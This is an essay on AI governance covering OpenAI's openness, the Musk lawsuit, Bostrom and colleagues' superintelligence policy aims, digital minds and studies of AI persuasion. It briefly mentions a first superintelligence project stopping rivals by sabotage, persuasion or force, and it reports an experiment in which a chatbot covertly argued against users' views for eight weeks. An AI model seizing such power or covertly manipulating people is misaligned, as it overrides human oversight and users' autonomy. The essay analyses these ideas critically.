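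On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The legal limit was three years, and they concluded he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than that. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

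The court therefore did not decide whether the founders' statements had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff. Even a victory for Musk might have settled little about openness, since a jury could have found that OpenAI misused charitable money without finding that it had to share its code.

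Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably need another trial before any court ruled on the founding promise.

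### Safety or commerce

| Step | Kind of openness that shrank | Reasons OpenAI gave | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model's weights, for nine months | Safety | Safety |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Weights | Money, the cost of running it, safety | Both |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Science | Competition, safety | Mostly commerce |
| o1, 2024 | Science and the model's reasoning | Competition, user experience, monitoring | Mostly commerce |
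| Cryptography, 2026 | Discoveries by its models | Safety | Safety |

These judgements rest largely on who could have used the withheld information. A spammer could have used GPT-2's weights immediately. Hardly anyone could have misused GPT-4's parameter count, because training such a model would still have required a huge budget, and the companies that had one were OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI's handling of its older models also helps show whether safety explains its secrecy. It released GPT-2's full weights, though never the training data, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. But when it released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it had still not released GPT-3, which was five years old and much weaker. Safety can't explain that, but the reason may be mundane. Few people wanted GPT-3 by then, and releasing it could have created legal trouble over its training text.

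OpenAI kept publishing safety research, as the Charter had led people to expect. In 2022 it described in detail how it trained models on human feedback, and it later published work on monitoring a model's reasoning. A developer worried about safety would publish such papers, but they are weak evidence of motive because they also bring prestige and recruits. OpenAI was less open about itself. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Former staff could have spoken about how the company was run without helping anyone build a dangerous AI. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

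Secrecy aimed at competitors is the hardest case, because it can serve both safety and commercial interests. If a close race leads developers to neglect safety, withholding GPT-4's design could have made the world safer even if OpenAI did it for profit. How a developer uses its lead would distinguish the motives. OpenAI says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training finished, which supports the safety explanation. But it released ChatGPT during those months, and ChatGPT's success set off a rush of investment by rivals.

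## Policy aims for superintelligence: the method, efficiency and allocation

People with different politics judge a developer's use of its lead by different standards. A libertarian and a socialist could agree on every fact in OpenAI's history and still want opposite things from the company. In their policy paper, Bostrom and colleagues look for aims that both should take more seriously if superintelligence is coming, without deciding whose politics are right.

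### The vector field approach

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change whatever view a person already holds. Philosophers who want to draw policy advice from moral theory usually instead argue for one theory, or assume several in turn and work out what each implies. If a person thinks states should give some aim an emphasis of X today, then under the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, the person should give that aim an emphasis of f_Y(X), where f is some fairly simple function.

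They illustrate this with economic equality. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a libertarian gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10, a centrist 5 and a socialist 8. If superintelligence would move most income from workers to the owners of machines, each might have reason to add 1, which gives 3, 6 and 9. They would still disagree about how much equality matters, but they would agree on the direction in which policy should move. On a map of political views, this puts an arrow at every point, a pattern mathematicians call a vector field. The change can also be more complicated than adding 1, since some kinds of inequality might stop mattering in a very rich world while others become more important.

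The approach fails if the arrows have no pattern. If the libertarian should add 3, the centrist subtract 2 and the socialist change nothing, then f is only a lookup table with a separate entry for every ideology, and analysts would have to go back to examining each one separately. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that some patterns exist, so analysts have to check each aim against views that might conflict with it.

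Bostrom and colleagues also require that a change of policy remain desirable when everyone adopts it, a condition they call universalizability. The condition matters because a pattern alone can yield a bad general lesson. Suppose superintelligence gave country A a stronger reason to attack country B, and B a stronger reason to attack A. The general lesson would be that countries should put more emphasis on attacking each other, but nobody would want them all to do so.

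### Speed, safety and order

The efficiency aims concern the total amount of good that people can get out of superintelligence. *Expeditious progress* is based on how large that total might be. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could soon lead to much longer and healthier lives and eventually to the settlement of other star systems, so wasting the opportunity would be an unusually serious mistake. The aim is to make it very likely that safe superintelligence is eventually developed, and to have useful applications soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them.

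In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp dispute the values behind this kind of reasoning. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which treats a failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology as an existential catastrophe. They point out that on this definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress counts as a worst case, along with extinction. Someone who would be content with such a future has little reason to give extra weight to reaching superintelligence eventually. The objection applies less to the second part of the aim, since most people want cures for their illnesses whatever they think about the distant future.

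Bostrom and colleagues note that someone who cares little about years far in the future might want superintelligence delayed until they are close to death, because its arrival could bring a brief period of extra danger.

The *AI safety* aim rests on the claim that the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity is not very small. A policy should therefore score better if it would lead to more effort on safety, weighted by quality. Developers should have methods that make AI behave as intended without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance, and reasons to use them.

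This assumes that somebody should build superintelligence once such methods exist. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers who consider AI the greatest danger recommend research into building it safely but rarely recommend stopping, when the same field is often more willing to ban dangerous experiments in biology. The policy paper allows a delay, even a long one, but a permanent ban would contradict the first part of expeditious progress. Anyone who thinks the control problem has no solution should reject the two aims as a pair, although they can still accept the claim about risk.

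Speed and safety conflict whenever safety work takes time, and the vector field approach doesn't settle the conflict, because it raises the weight of both. Suppose someone gives speed a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 3. If the special circumstances double both weights, the person will choose between a faster plan and a safer one as before. The change affects only choices between these aims and others, such as national prestige. To choose between speed and safety, people need to estimate how much safer a delay would make AI and decide how much future generations count. Bostrom later recommended fast development followed by a short pause, to try to get some of both.

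*Non-turbulence* is the least controversial of the efficiency aims. Countries usually need years or decades to negotiate and carry out a treaty, but superintelligence could transform the economy in less time. Existing agreements might break down, and governments might rush through bad laws or pass good ones too late. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that policy should put more weight on keeping order and adapting smoothly.

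But order is worth less to people whose institutions treat them badly. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated policing and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even wider elites. For people under such a regime, too much stability may be more dangerous than too little. The aim therefore seems to need an exception for institutions that deserve to fall, and people with different politics will disagree about which ones do.

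### Conditional stabilization and its critics

The aim that has most alarmed critics is *conditional stabilization*. Superintelligence might make it possible to invent a device that is cheap to build and could destroy humanity, or it might set off races in which competitors who take precautions would fall behind. If only drastic measures could prevent a catastrophe, Bostrom and colleagues want someone to take them in time. They say this could require, for example, establishing a singleton, placing the whole world under intensive surveillance, or strictly suppressing dangerous technology or scientific knowledge.

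Bostrom and colleagues suggest some mild preparations, such as having scholars study how world government might work and having governments practise by solving today's coordination problems. But they also say it might be better to develop AI in a way that gives some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. Forethought describes how, in practice, the first project to build superintelligence might stop all others by sabotage, persuasion or force.

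This suggestion is hard to reconcile with universalizability. If every great power sought a decisive advantage in order to stabilise the world, they would race one another for it, and the result would resemble the case in which countries all have more reason to attack each other. The aim is universalizable only if people don't care who holds the power, but governments care very much about that.

Bostrom made a fuller argument for stabilization in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He suggests that there may be a level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has first fixed two weaknesses in how it is governed: states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems. In one of his thought experiments, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World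 Hypothesis*, a physicist discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh.

Cremer and Kemp describe the most extreme version of surveillance Bostrom considers. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. State employees would monitor the recordings and could send drones or police before anyone committed a crime. AI would monitor the employees for misuse. Cremer and Kemp argue that this could help create the kind of dystopia it is supposed to prevent.

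Cremer and Kemp draw their evidence mainly from the history of emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still underpin much of American surveillance. Fear of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to build up unprecedented secrecy in its military and intelligence services. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. They call governments' tendency to reassert their authority in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex".

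These cases show that a real threat can lead to a lasting loss of liberty. They are weaker evidence that emergency measures fail to protect people, because governments may use more of their powers when the response to a disaster is already going badly. Another of Cremer and Kemp's arguments applies more directly to AI. The organisations most likely to create catastrophic technology are armed forces, huge technology companies and powerful states. These organisations often control the surveillance too, so cameras on every citizen would do little to stop a secret government laboratory.

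Other critics doubt that the danger is as great as Bostrom suggests. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue without limit. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that his hypothesis is true, but The Next Web (2019) quotes him as saying that it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident" that it is false.

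Bostrom can defend the aim by pointing to the word "conditional". He and his co-authors recommend drastic measures only if the alternative is catastrophe, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would also end every democracy. This is a good argument for acting in a proven emergency. But according to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom's 2019 paper states that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the dangerous technology. Governments would then have to set up the surveillance without knowing whether the emergency would ever come, so the condition offers less protection than it seems to.

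The disagreement depends on whether surveillance would remove more existential risk than it adds. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone will invent a cheap doomsday device, and that worldwide surveillance would prevent the catastrophe in four cases out of five. Surveillance would then remove 4 percentage points of existential risk. But it could also lead to a permanent world tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe. If the chance of that were 5 percent, surveillance would increase the total risk, whereas at 1 percent it would reduce it. Nobody can estimate either risk well, but history gives much more evidence about the abuse of surveillance than about doomsday devices.

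Cremer and Kemp would prefer to stop dangerous technologies before drastic measures seem necessary. They point to a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it. However, a worldwide ban on advanced AI would also suppress a dangerous technology, so it could count as stabilization. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which drastic restrictions the world might need and who should decide, and less about whether it might need any. A ban on training the largest AI systems might also require less intrusive monitoring than a ban on a cheap weapon, since developers need enormous data centres.

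Suppressing knowledge can also be mild or severe. Anthropic and OpenAI can end their secrecy about the weaknesses they found in cryptography once organisations have replaced the vulnerable systems. A dangerous recipe with no remedy would have to stay secret forever, and somebody would need lasting authority over what scientists may publish.

### Compensation for a risk that people did not choose

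The allocation aims concern who gets the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would die along with the people who built superintelligence if it destroyed humanity, fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. This aim, which they call *universal benefit*, covers everyone who is alive at the transition or could be harmed by it.

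The inference works only for people who give fairness some weight. In the method's terms, f here multiplies the weight a view already gives to fairness instead of adding to it, so a weight of zero stays at zero. Few people give fairness no weight, so the aim should have wide support.

Bostrom and colleagues generalise the argument into a Risk Compensation Principle. Courts usually award compensation after someone has suffered harm, but this fails if the victim is dead or the culprit can't pay. Policymakers should therefore consider compensating people for the risk itself. Suppose a factory gives each of 1,000 villagers a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. On average it will kill one villager, who can't then be compensated, but it could pay all 1,000 for accepting the risk. Bostrom and colleagues caution that innovators might abandon valuable experiments if they had to pay for every risk they impose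 on strangers and got no credit for benefiting them.

Sharing the benefits with everyone makes an imposed risk less unfair, but it doesn't give developers permission to impose it. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a stranger without asking, even if the operation will probably help and the surgeon pays generously. The girl might prefer a world without superintelligence, and no one has asked her. Her compensation is also worth nothing to her in the outcome she has most reason to fear. A large enough share could make the gamble worthwhile from her own point of view, but developers would be making that judgement for her. Cremer and Kemp argue that people should decide democratically which risks to take.

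### A small share of a vast economy

*Epsilon-magnanimity* is the aim of ensuring that at least a tiny share of a vast economy goes to things that many people value a little and hardly anyone opposes, such as ending poverty or protecting animals. The name comes from the Greek letter epsilon, which mathematicians use for a very small positive number. The special circumstance behind this aim is extreme wealth. A poor state that gives 0.1 percent of its income to foreign aid changes the world very little, but the same share from an extremely rich state might be enough for everyone on Earth to live very well. Whether the rich state gives 0.1 percent or 10 percent may then matter less than whether it gives anything.

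Bostrom and colleagues think that in a very rich world, making complete selfishness unlikely becomes more important than raising the average level of altruism. Suppose one possible ruler is equally likely to give away 10 percent of the economy or nothing, while another is certain to give away 0.1 percent. The first gives 50 times as much on average and would be the better choice today. In a world so rich that 0.1 percent is enough for everyone else, the second is better because nobody risks ending up with nothing.

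In one of their examples, 5 percent of world output pays everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. This would cost $304 trillion a year for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, so world output would have to be 20 times that, or about $6 quadrillion.

| How output in 2017 is measured | World output in 2017 | Growth needed | What 5 percent would have paid each person in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At market exchange rates | $81 trillion | About 75-fold | About $530 |
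| Adjusted for local prices | $128 trillion | About 50-fold | About $840 |

Either way, the economy would have to double about six times. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, thinks human-level machine intelligence could make the economy double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years. If people were willing to give only 0.1 percent, the economy would have to double nearly six more times before everyone could have the same income.

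The calculation assumes that the population will stay the same and that $40,000 will still buy what it buys now. The second assumption may hold for food, medicine and entertainment, which machines could produce cheaply, but a house in the centre of Paris might cost far more. Some people also want more than their neighbours have, which growth cannot give to everyone.

Bostrom returned to the argument in his 2025 paper on open global investment in AI companies. He calculates that if one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent of them, everyone now alive could have ten solar systems. But he gives reasons not to rely on this: there may be other claimants to those resources, and rich people and states might behave differently after such a profound change. He also thinks the prospect may not seem realistic enough to reassure anyone beforehand, so countries might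 still race desperately for a larger share.

Even if the money arrives, dependence is also a problem. People who live on a tiny share of someone else's wealth can eat well and still have no say in how the owner uses the rest, and the owner could change their mind. A guaranteed share is therefore much more valuable than an expected one, but people would need enough power of their own to enforce the guarantee.

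### Continuity and redistribution

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways superintelligence could upset the distribution of wealth and power. One is *concentration*, in which a few actors end up with much more than the rest. The other is *permutation*, in which the ranking changes and those at the top today may lose their place. They argue that extreme versions of both are more likely than usual, without claiming that either is likely. Machines that replace workers would move income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. The first project to succeed might gain enough power to decide everything, and rapid change could ruin some businesses and enrich others by luck.

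Nobody knew in 2018 who would build superintelligence, which gave most people a reason to insure themselves. Bostrom and colleagues compare the situation to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. They suggest that most people would rather have certain power over their own life than a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none. Both options give power over one life on average, so the preference shows that people value additional power less the more they have, as is usually true of money. People and countries should therefore welcome an arrangement in which the winner shares some of the gains with everyone else.

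Bostrom and colleagues derive the aim of *continuity* from this. Institutions should remain stable enough for people to make such arrangements and rely on them, and neither concentration nor permutation should be larger than necessary.

One objection to continuity is that it protects people who are already rich and powerful. Suppose nine people have $1 each and a tenth has $11. If all ten swap places at random, each of the nine has a one in ten chance of getting $11 and otherwise still has $1. None of the nine can lose money, while the rich person has a nine in ten chance of losing $10. Disruption aside, a selfish poor person should welcome the swap, so more continuity isn't in everyone's interest.

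Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such a swap would benefit the poor on average. They reply that people who favour redistribution on unselfish grounds want less inequality, and a swap would leave inequality unchanged. That is true, but it defends only the aim's warning against concentration. Someone who thinks today's distribution is unjust can accept that warning and still see no reason to preserve the current ranking. Cremer and Kemp mention evidence from historian Walter Scheidel that inequality within countries tends to rise until a collapse, a pandemic, a revolution or a war of mass mobilisation reduces it. If he is right, a smooth transition would remove the main force that has made societies more equal in the past, and governments would need to redistribute deliberately.

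Continuity doesn't rule that out. A basic income of $40,000 could end poverty without changing who is richest, and it would use only 5 percent of output. But this is a much smaller aim than economic equality, because a few people could still own the other 95 percent.

Continuity conflicts more sharply with conditional stabilization, because continuity is meant to stop one actor from controlling everything, while stabilization may require that some actor be able to take control. A voluntary agreement among many states could achieve both aims, but it might take longer to reach than an emergency allows.

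### Later proposals for sharing the gains

The policy paper leaves concrete proposals to others, but two of its authors, Dafoe and Flynn, soon helped to develop one. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. According to EA Forum's *Windfall clause*, Bostrom first suggested the idea.

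The amount would depend on a company's yearly profits as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this scale as an illustration, and it works like the brackets of an income tax:

| Profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | None |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
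| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profits.

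That would be an enormous sum for charity, but only about $64 for each of 7.6 billion people. To pay everyone $40,000 in the $6 quadrillion economy, a single company would have to earn about 16 percent of world output. If two equal companies shared the same profits, they would together owe only about 2.9 percent of world output instead of 5, because neither would reach the top bracket. The scale therefore works best in the case that most worried O'Keefe and colleagues, in which one company becomes far richer than any in history, and would raise much less if several companies shared the gains.

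They give companies several reasons to sign. A promise could please customers, attract socially minded researchers and make governments less likely to seize or heavily tax the company. Its expected cost is also low, because huge profits are unlikely. The money could insure people against losing their jobs to AI, which would reduce turbulence as well as poverty.

The low cost is also the proposal's main weakness. Managers have a duty to their shareholders, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to be less willing to sign if they are likely to earn a windfall soon. The companies that sign most readily may therefore be the ones least likely to pay. Insurance against someone else's victory appeals to everyone while a veil of ignorance hides the winner, but a company that expects to win has little reason to buy it.

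O'Keefe and colleagues also consider how a company might escape its promise. The clause could cover parent companies and subsidiaries, so that a company could not avoid paying by moving profits between them. Investors might prefer competitors that had not signed, which would put responsible companies at a disadvantage. To limit this, signatories could give away shares instead of cash, and new investors could get a prior claim on the profits. None of these measures would help if a company became more powerful than the courts, because the clause depends on legal institutions continuing to function. Those institutions would be under the most strain when the largest payments fell due.

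Bostrom's 2025 proposal to spread ownership of AI companies around the world would give shareholders a right to part of the profits, so they would not have to rely on donations. He prefers to use existing property law because it has been tested for a long time and many powerful people have an interest in defending it.

Bostrom compares the result with an AI project run by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. A nationalised project would have one of about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, because the other 95.8 percent of the world's people would have none. This is a fair egalitarian point against nationalisation, but both numbers are extremely high, and the girl in Azerbaijan would probably own nothing in either case. Bostrom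 replies that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and that states could tax the profits to fund aid. Both would be voluntary, so his model makes universal benefit possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Votes could be distributed even less equally than profits. In one of Bostrom's examples, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others only one, and a company might reserve the shares with the most votes for its founders and other key parties. However, he would like both profits and votes to be widely spread.

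In a preface to the model, Bostrom writes that it is "basically the status quo", or at least that the status quo roughly approximates it, and that he doesn't hold it with very high conviction. Because the model is close to the status quo, it is easier to adopt than a new international organisation, but adopting it would change little for people who own no shares today. A company could combine it with a windfall clause, so that shareholders would give up part of their returns only in futures where AI had made them richest and they would miss the money least.

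## Policy aims on digital minds and on how decisions are made

Bostrom and colleagues think some software may one day have a mind that matters morally. Because software is easy to copy, the number of those entitled to a share of the gains might then double in a week, which would make a guaranteed share hard to promise. Their two population aims concern how people treat such minds and how many of them anyone may create. Their three process aims concern how people make decisions about superintelligence.

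### Mind crime

Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for computation that is wrong in itself, whatever its effects on the outside world. The main example is the mistreatment of a sentient mind inside a program. This could happen long before superintelligence. Many people believe that some animals are sentient, so an AI with similar abilities or a similar cognitive structure might be sentient too. It could also happen by accident. Developers often create many agents during training and set half-working versions against each other, and nobody knows how sophisticated such agents can become before they are sentient.

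Bostrom and colleagues give four reasons to take the danger seriously. Lawmakers have never had to consider the welfare of software, and the idea may strike them as silly, as the first laws against cruelty to animals did. A digital mind may also run unseen inside a chip, and it may have no face or voice to arouse sympathy. Today's chatbots learned from human writing and can describe distress fluently whether or not they feel any, so their words are poor evidence either way.

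The third reason is that it may be unclear what would harm such a mind. Something that would hurt an animal might not bother a program that interprets the same signal differently. A humanlike digital mind might care about survival, dignity or political participation as well as suffering. But engineers might be able to build a human-level AI that has no interest in avoiding what we would call exploitation.

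These problems are worse because digital minds are easy to copy. If a data centre ran a million copies of a mind at 100 times human speed, together they would live through about 11,400 years of experience in an hour. If that experience were bad, an enormous amount of suffering could occur before anyone noticed. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the vast majority of all minds that ever exist will be digital.

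"Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence" calls on AI developers and governments to avoid or minimize the mistreatment of digital minds. This would require more from a solution to the control problem, because an AI might create a suffering mind merely by thinking about one in enough detail. An ideal control method would therefore govern the AI's internal computation as well as its actions.

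Because there is no agreed test for sentience, it is hard to justify rejecting this aim on the grounds that machines certainly can't feel. In practice, protecting digital minds could also conflict with safety. Developers test AI systems by deceiving them, putting them under pressure and altering their goals, all of which might wrong a humanlike mind. The policy paper doesn't say how to weigh those wrongs against the danger of releasing an untested system.

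### Population growth and incomes

Even if everyone treated digital minds well, there could be too many of them. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to state support for children. Rich countries let people have as many children as they can and provide for the children when parents fail to. This works because a person can have only a limited number of children. If parents could create any number and some wanted far more than others, the state would soon run out of money.

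Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a fund pays each digital citizen $40,000 a year and that each costs $400 a year to run. If the fund stays the same size and the population doubles every week, each citizen's share falls to the running cost in less than seven weeks. Even if the fund doubled every month, which is as fast as Hanson thinks the economy might grow, this would take about two weeks longer. Human populations can also outgrow their resources, but this takes many generations, which gives governments time to respond.

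The example concerns minds that live on transfers, but minds that work for a living can end up just as poor by competing with their own copies. Bostrom feared this Malthusian outcome in a world of many rival powers.

Bostrom and colleagues say societies can either set conditions for creating new minds or accept that vast numbers of them may get only what they need to keep working, and that their owners will shut them down once they stop being profitable. They prefer setting conditions, especially if the most productive workers turn out to have little joy in their lives. For example, a creator might first have to set aside enough money to guarantee the new mind a decent life. While the economy kept growing, the state could also waive this requirement for some new minds, as long as the population grew no faster.

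The payment would protect new minds from poverty, but it would make reproduction easiest for the rich. Like laws to protect digital workers, the rule would need worldwide enforcement. To detect secret copies, an authority would have to know a great deal about what everyone's computers were doing, which raises the same worries about surveillance as conditional stabilization.

### The voting trilemma

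Copying also threatens democracy. Suppose 600 people in a town support a tax, while 400 people and one digital citizen with an equal vote oppose it. If the digital citizen makes 200 copies of itself, which share its opinions, the tax loses by 601 votes to 600. At $10 a copy, the citizen has bought the result for $2,000. The supporters could pay for copies too, and the side willing to spend more would win.

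Bostrom and colleagues describe the choice as a trilemma:

1. Society can deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds that are just like humans in how they function and what they experience.
2. It can restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify for a vote.
3. It can accept that people will buy political power by making copies, which wastes money and leaves those who can't or won't pay with little influence.

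In a footnote they suggest a version of the first option in which voting rights are inherited. A person who creates a copy or has a child splits their vote with the new person, so that each "clan" keeps the same total. They also mention Hanson's proposal to give more voting power to minds that run on faster computers. Here is what happens in the town if the digital citizen becomes 1,000 identical minds:

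| Voting rule | For the tax | Against |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 600 | 1,400 |
| Copies split the original's vote | 600 | 401 |
| Votes weighted by speed, with all the copies sharing one computer | 600 | 401 |
| Votes weighted by speed, with a computer for each copy | 600 | 1,400 |

Weighting digital minds' votes by how fast they run stops people from gaining influence through many slow, cheap copies, but someone rich enough to buy the computers can still gain it by running many fast ones. Dividing one vote among all the copies of a mind removes the political reason for copying.

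But splitting votes also has serious drawbacks. The rule applies to biological children too, so adults would have unequal political rights depending on how many children their parents had. If each clan keeps its total, the only child of two voters eventually has two votes, while each of four siblings has half a vote.

The rule also leaves large digital populations nearly powerless. The 1,000 copies in the town might lead separate lives and have different interests, yet each would have a thousandth of a vote. If digital minds became the majority of all persons, the electorate could ignore their welfare. The rule would therefore make mind crime harder to prevent, even though it protects democracy from copying.

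The rule also has a gap. Companies build most AI systems today, and a company has no vote to split, so a mind that a company trained from scratch would presumably inherit none. Restricting the creation of voters therefore looks like the best of the three options, since it would also help to prevent the collapse in incomes, though it is probably the hardest to enforce.

### What happened to these aims later

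Bostrom developed these ideas further with Carl Shulman, his co-author on the race model. They argued that some digital minds might have stronger moral claims than any human, because they could gain far more well-being from the same resources or because they had a higher moral status. Ignoring such claims could be a moral catastrophe, but giving these minds everything they could benefit from might be disastrous for humanity. Shulman and Bostrom wanted people to think in advance about which kinds of minds to create. They also argued that freedom of speech and reproduction might need limits for minds with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws limit what billionaires can do with their money.

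AI companies have taken a few small steps. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do. That November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. These measures cost little and respond to the uncertainty about what would harm a digital mind, but they do not limit how many copies a company runs.

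Some American states have moved in the opposite direction by passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024. In effect, they chose the trilemma's first option before anyone knew whether an AI would ever qualify for a vote. These laws avoid the danger of bought elections for now, but they give no protection to a digital mind that can suffer.

### Wisdom, speed and adaptable norms

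The process aims concern how people govern the arrival of superintelligence, whatever outcome they hope for. The first is that decisions should draw on unusual amounts of first-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding. Bostrom and colleagues define wisdom as the ability "to reliably get the most important things at least approximately right", which includes abandoning a mistaken plan. Leaders can hire technical advisers, but they still have to choose the right ones and understand them. A leader who can't follow a technical argument may be stuck when two qualified experts disagree.

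Hardly anyone would object to the aim of wiser government, but it gives little guidance on how to get there. It is more useful for comparing institutions. For example, an agency with its own AI researchers would meet the aim better than a parliament that relies on briefings from the companies it regulates.

The second aim is speed and decisiveness. If AI changes the world within months, governments may need to amend constitutions quickly and put global rules in place much faster than countries can negotiate a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues add an alternative, the ability to slow AI development so that ordinary decision-making can keep up.

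The third aim is adaptability, meaning that societies should be able to revise laws and norms that no longer fit. For example, a life sentence may be just when a prisoner has a few decades left to live, but not if medicine extends that to a thousand years.

According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, the process aims will probably apply to any technological revolution, whereas the population aims depend more on the details of AI. That seems right for wisdom and speed, but the paper's main example of adaptability concerns something that only a very advanced AI could do.

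### The super-persuader

Consent makes many otherwise wrong actions acceptable. For example, a company may take someone's savings if that person agrees. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a *super-persuader*, an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost any belief or deal, unless that person has a similarly powerful AI to help them. In a world with such systems, they argue, agreement would be far from enough to make a deal acceptable.

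This is partly because consent is normally evidence that a deal is good for the person. Suppose that half of the offers someone receives are good for them, and that they accept 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. Then 80 percent of the deals they accept are good. If a super-persuader gets them to accept 98 percent of both kinds, only half of the deals they accept are good, so their agreement is no longer evidence that a deal is good for them.

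Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating people somewhat as the law now treats children. Consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal.

Researchers have since measured how persuasive real systems are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The effects below are relative to a chat about something unrelated to politics:

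| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
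| AI | A prompt telling it to use facts and evidence | About 13 points |

The AI seems to have won by sheer quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

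These systems are more persuasive than the experts, but they fall far short of the thought experiment. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Most opponents still did not support the policy, even though they had nothing at stake. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later.

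Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic setting. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

| Group | Effect on views about an economic policy |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view whenever the subject came up, for eight weeks | 1 percentage point |
| An ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points |
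| An ordinary chatbot only | (comparison group) |

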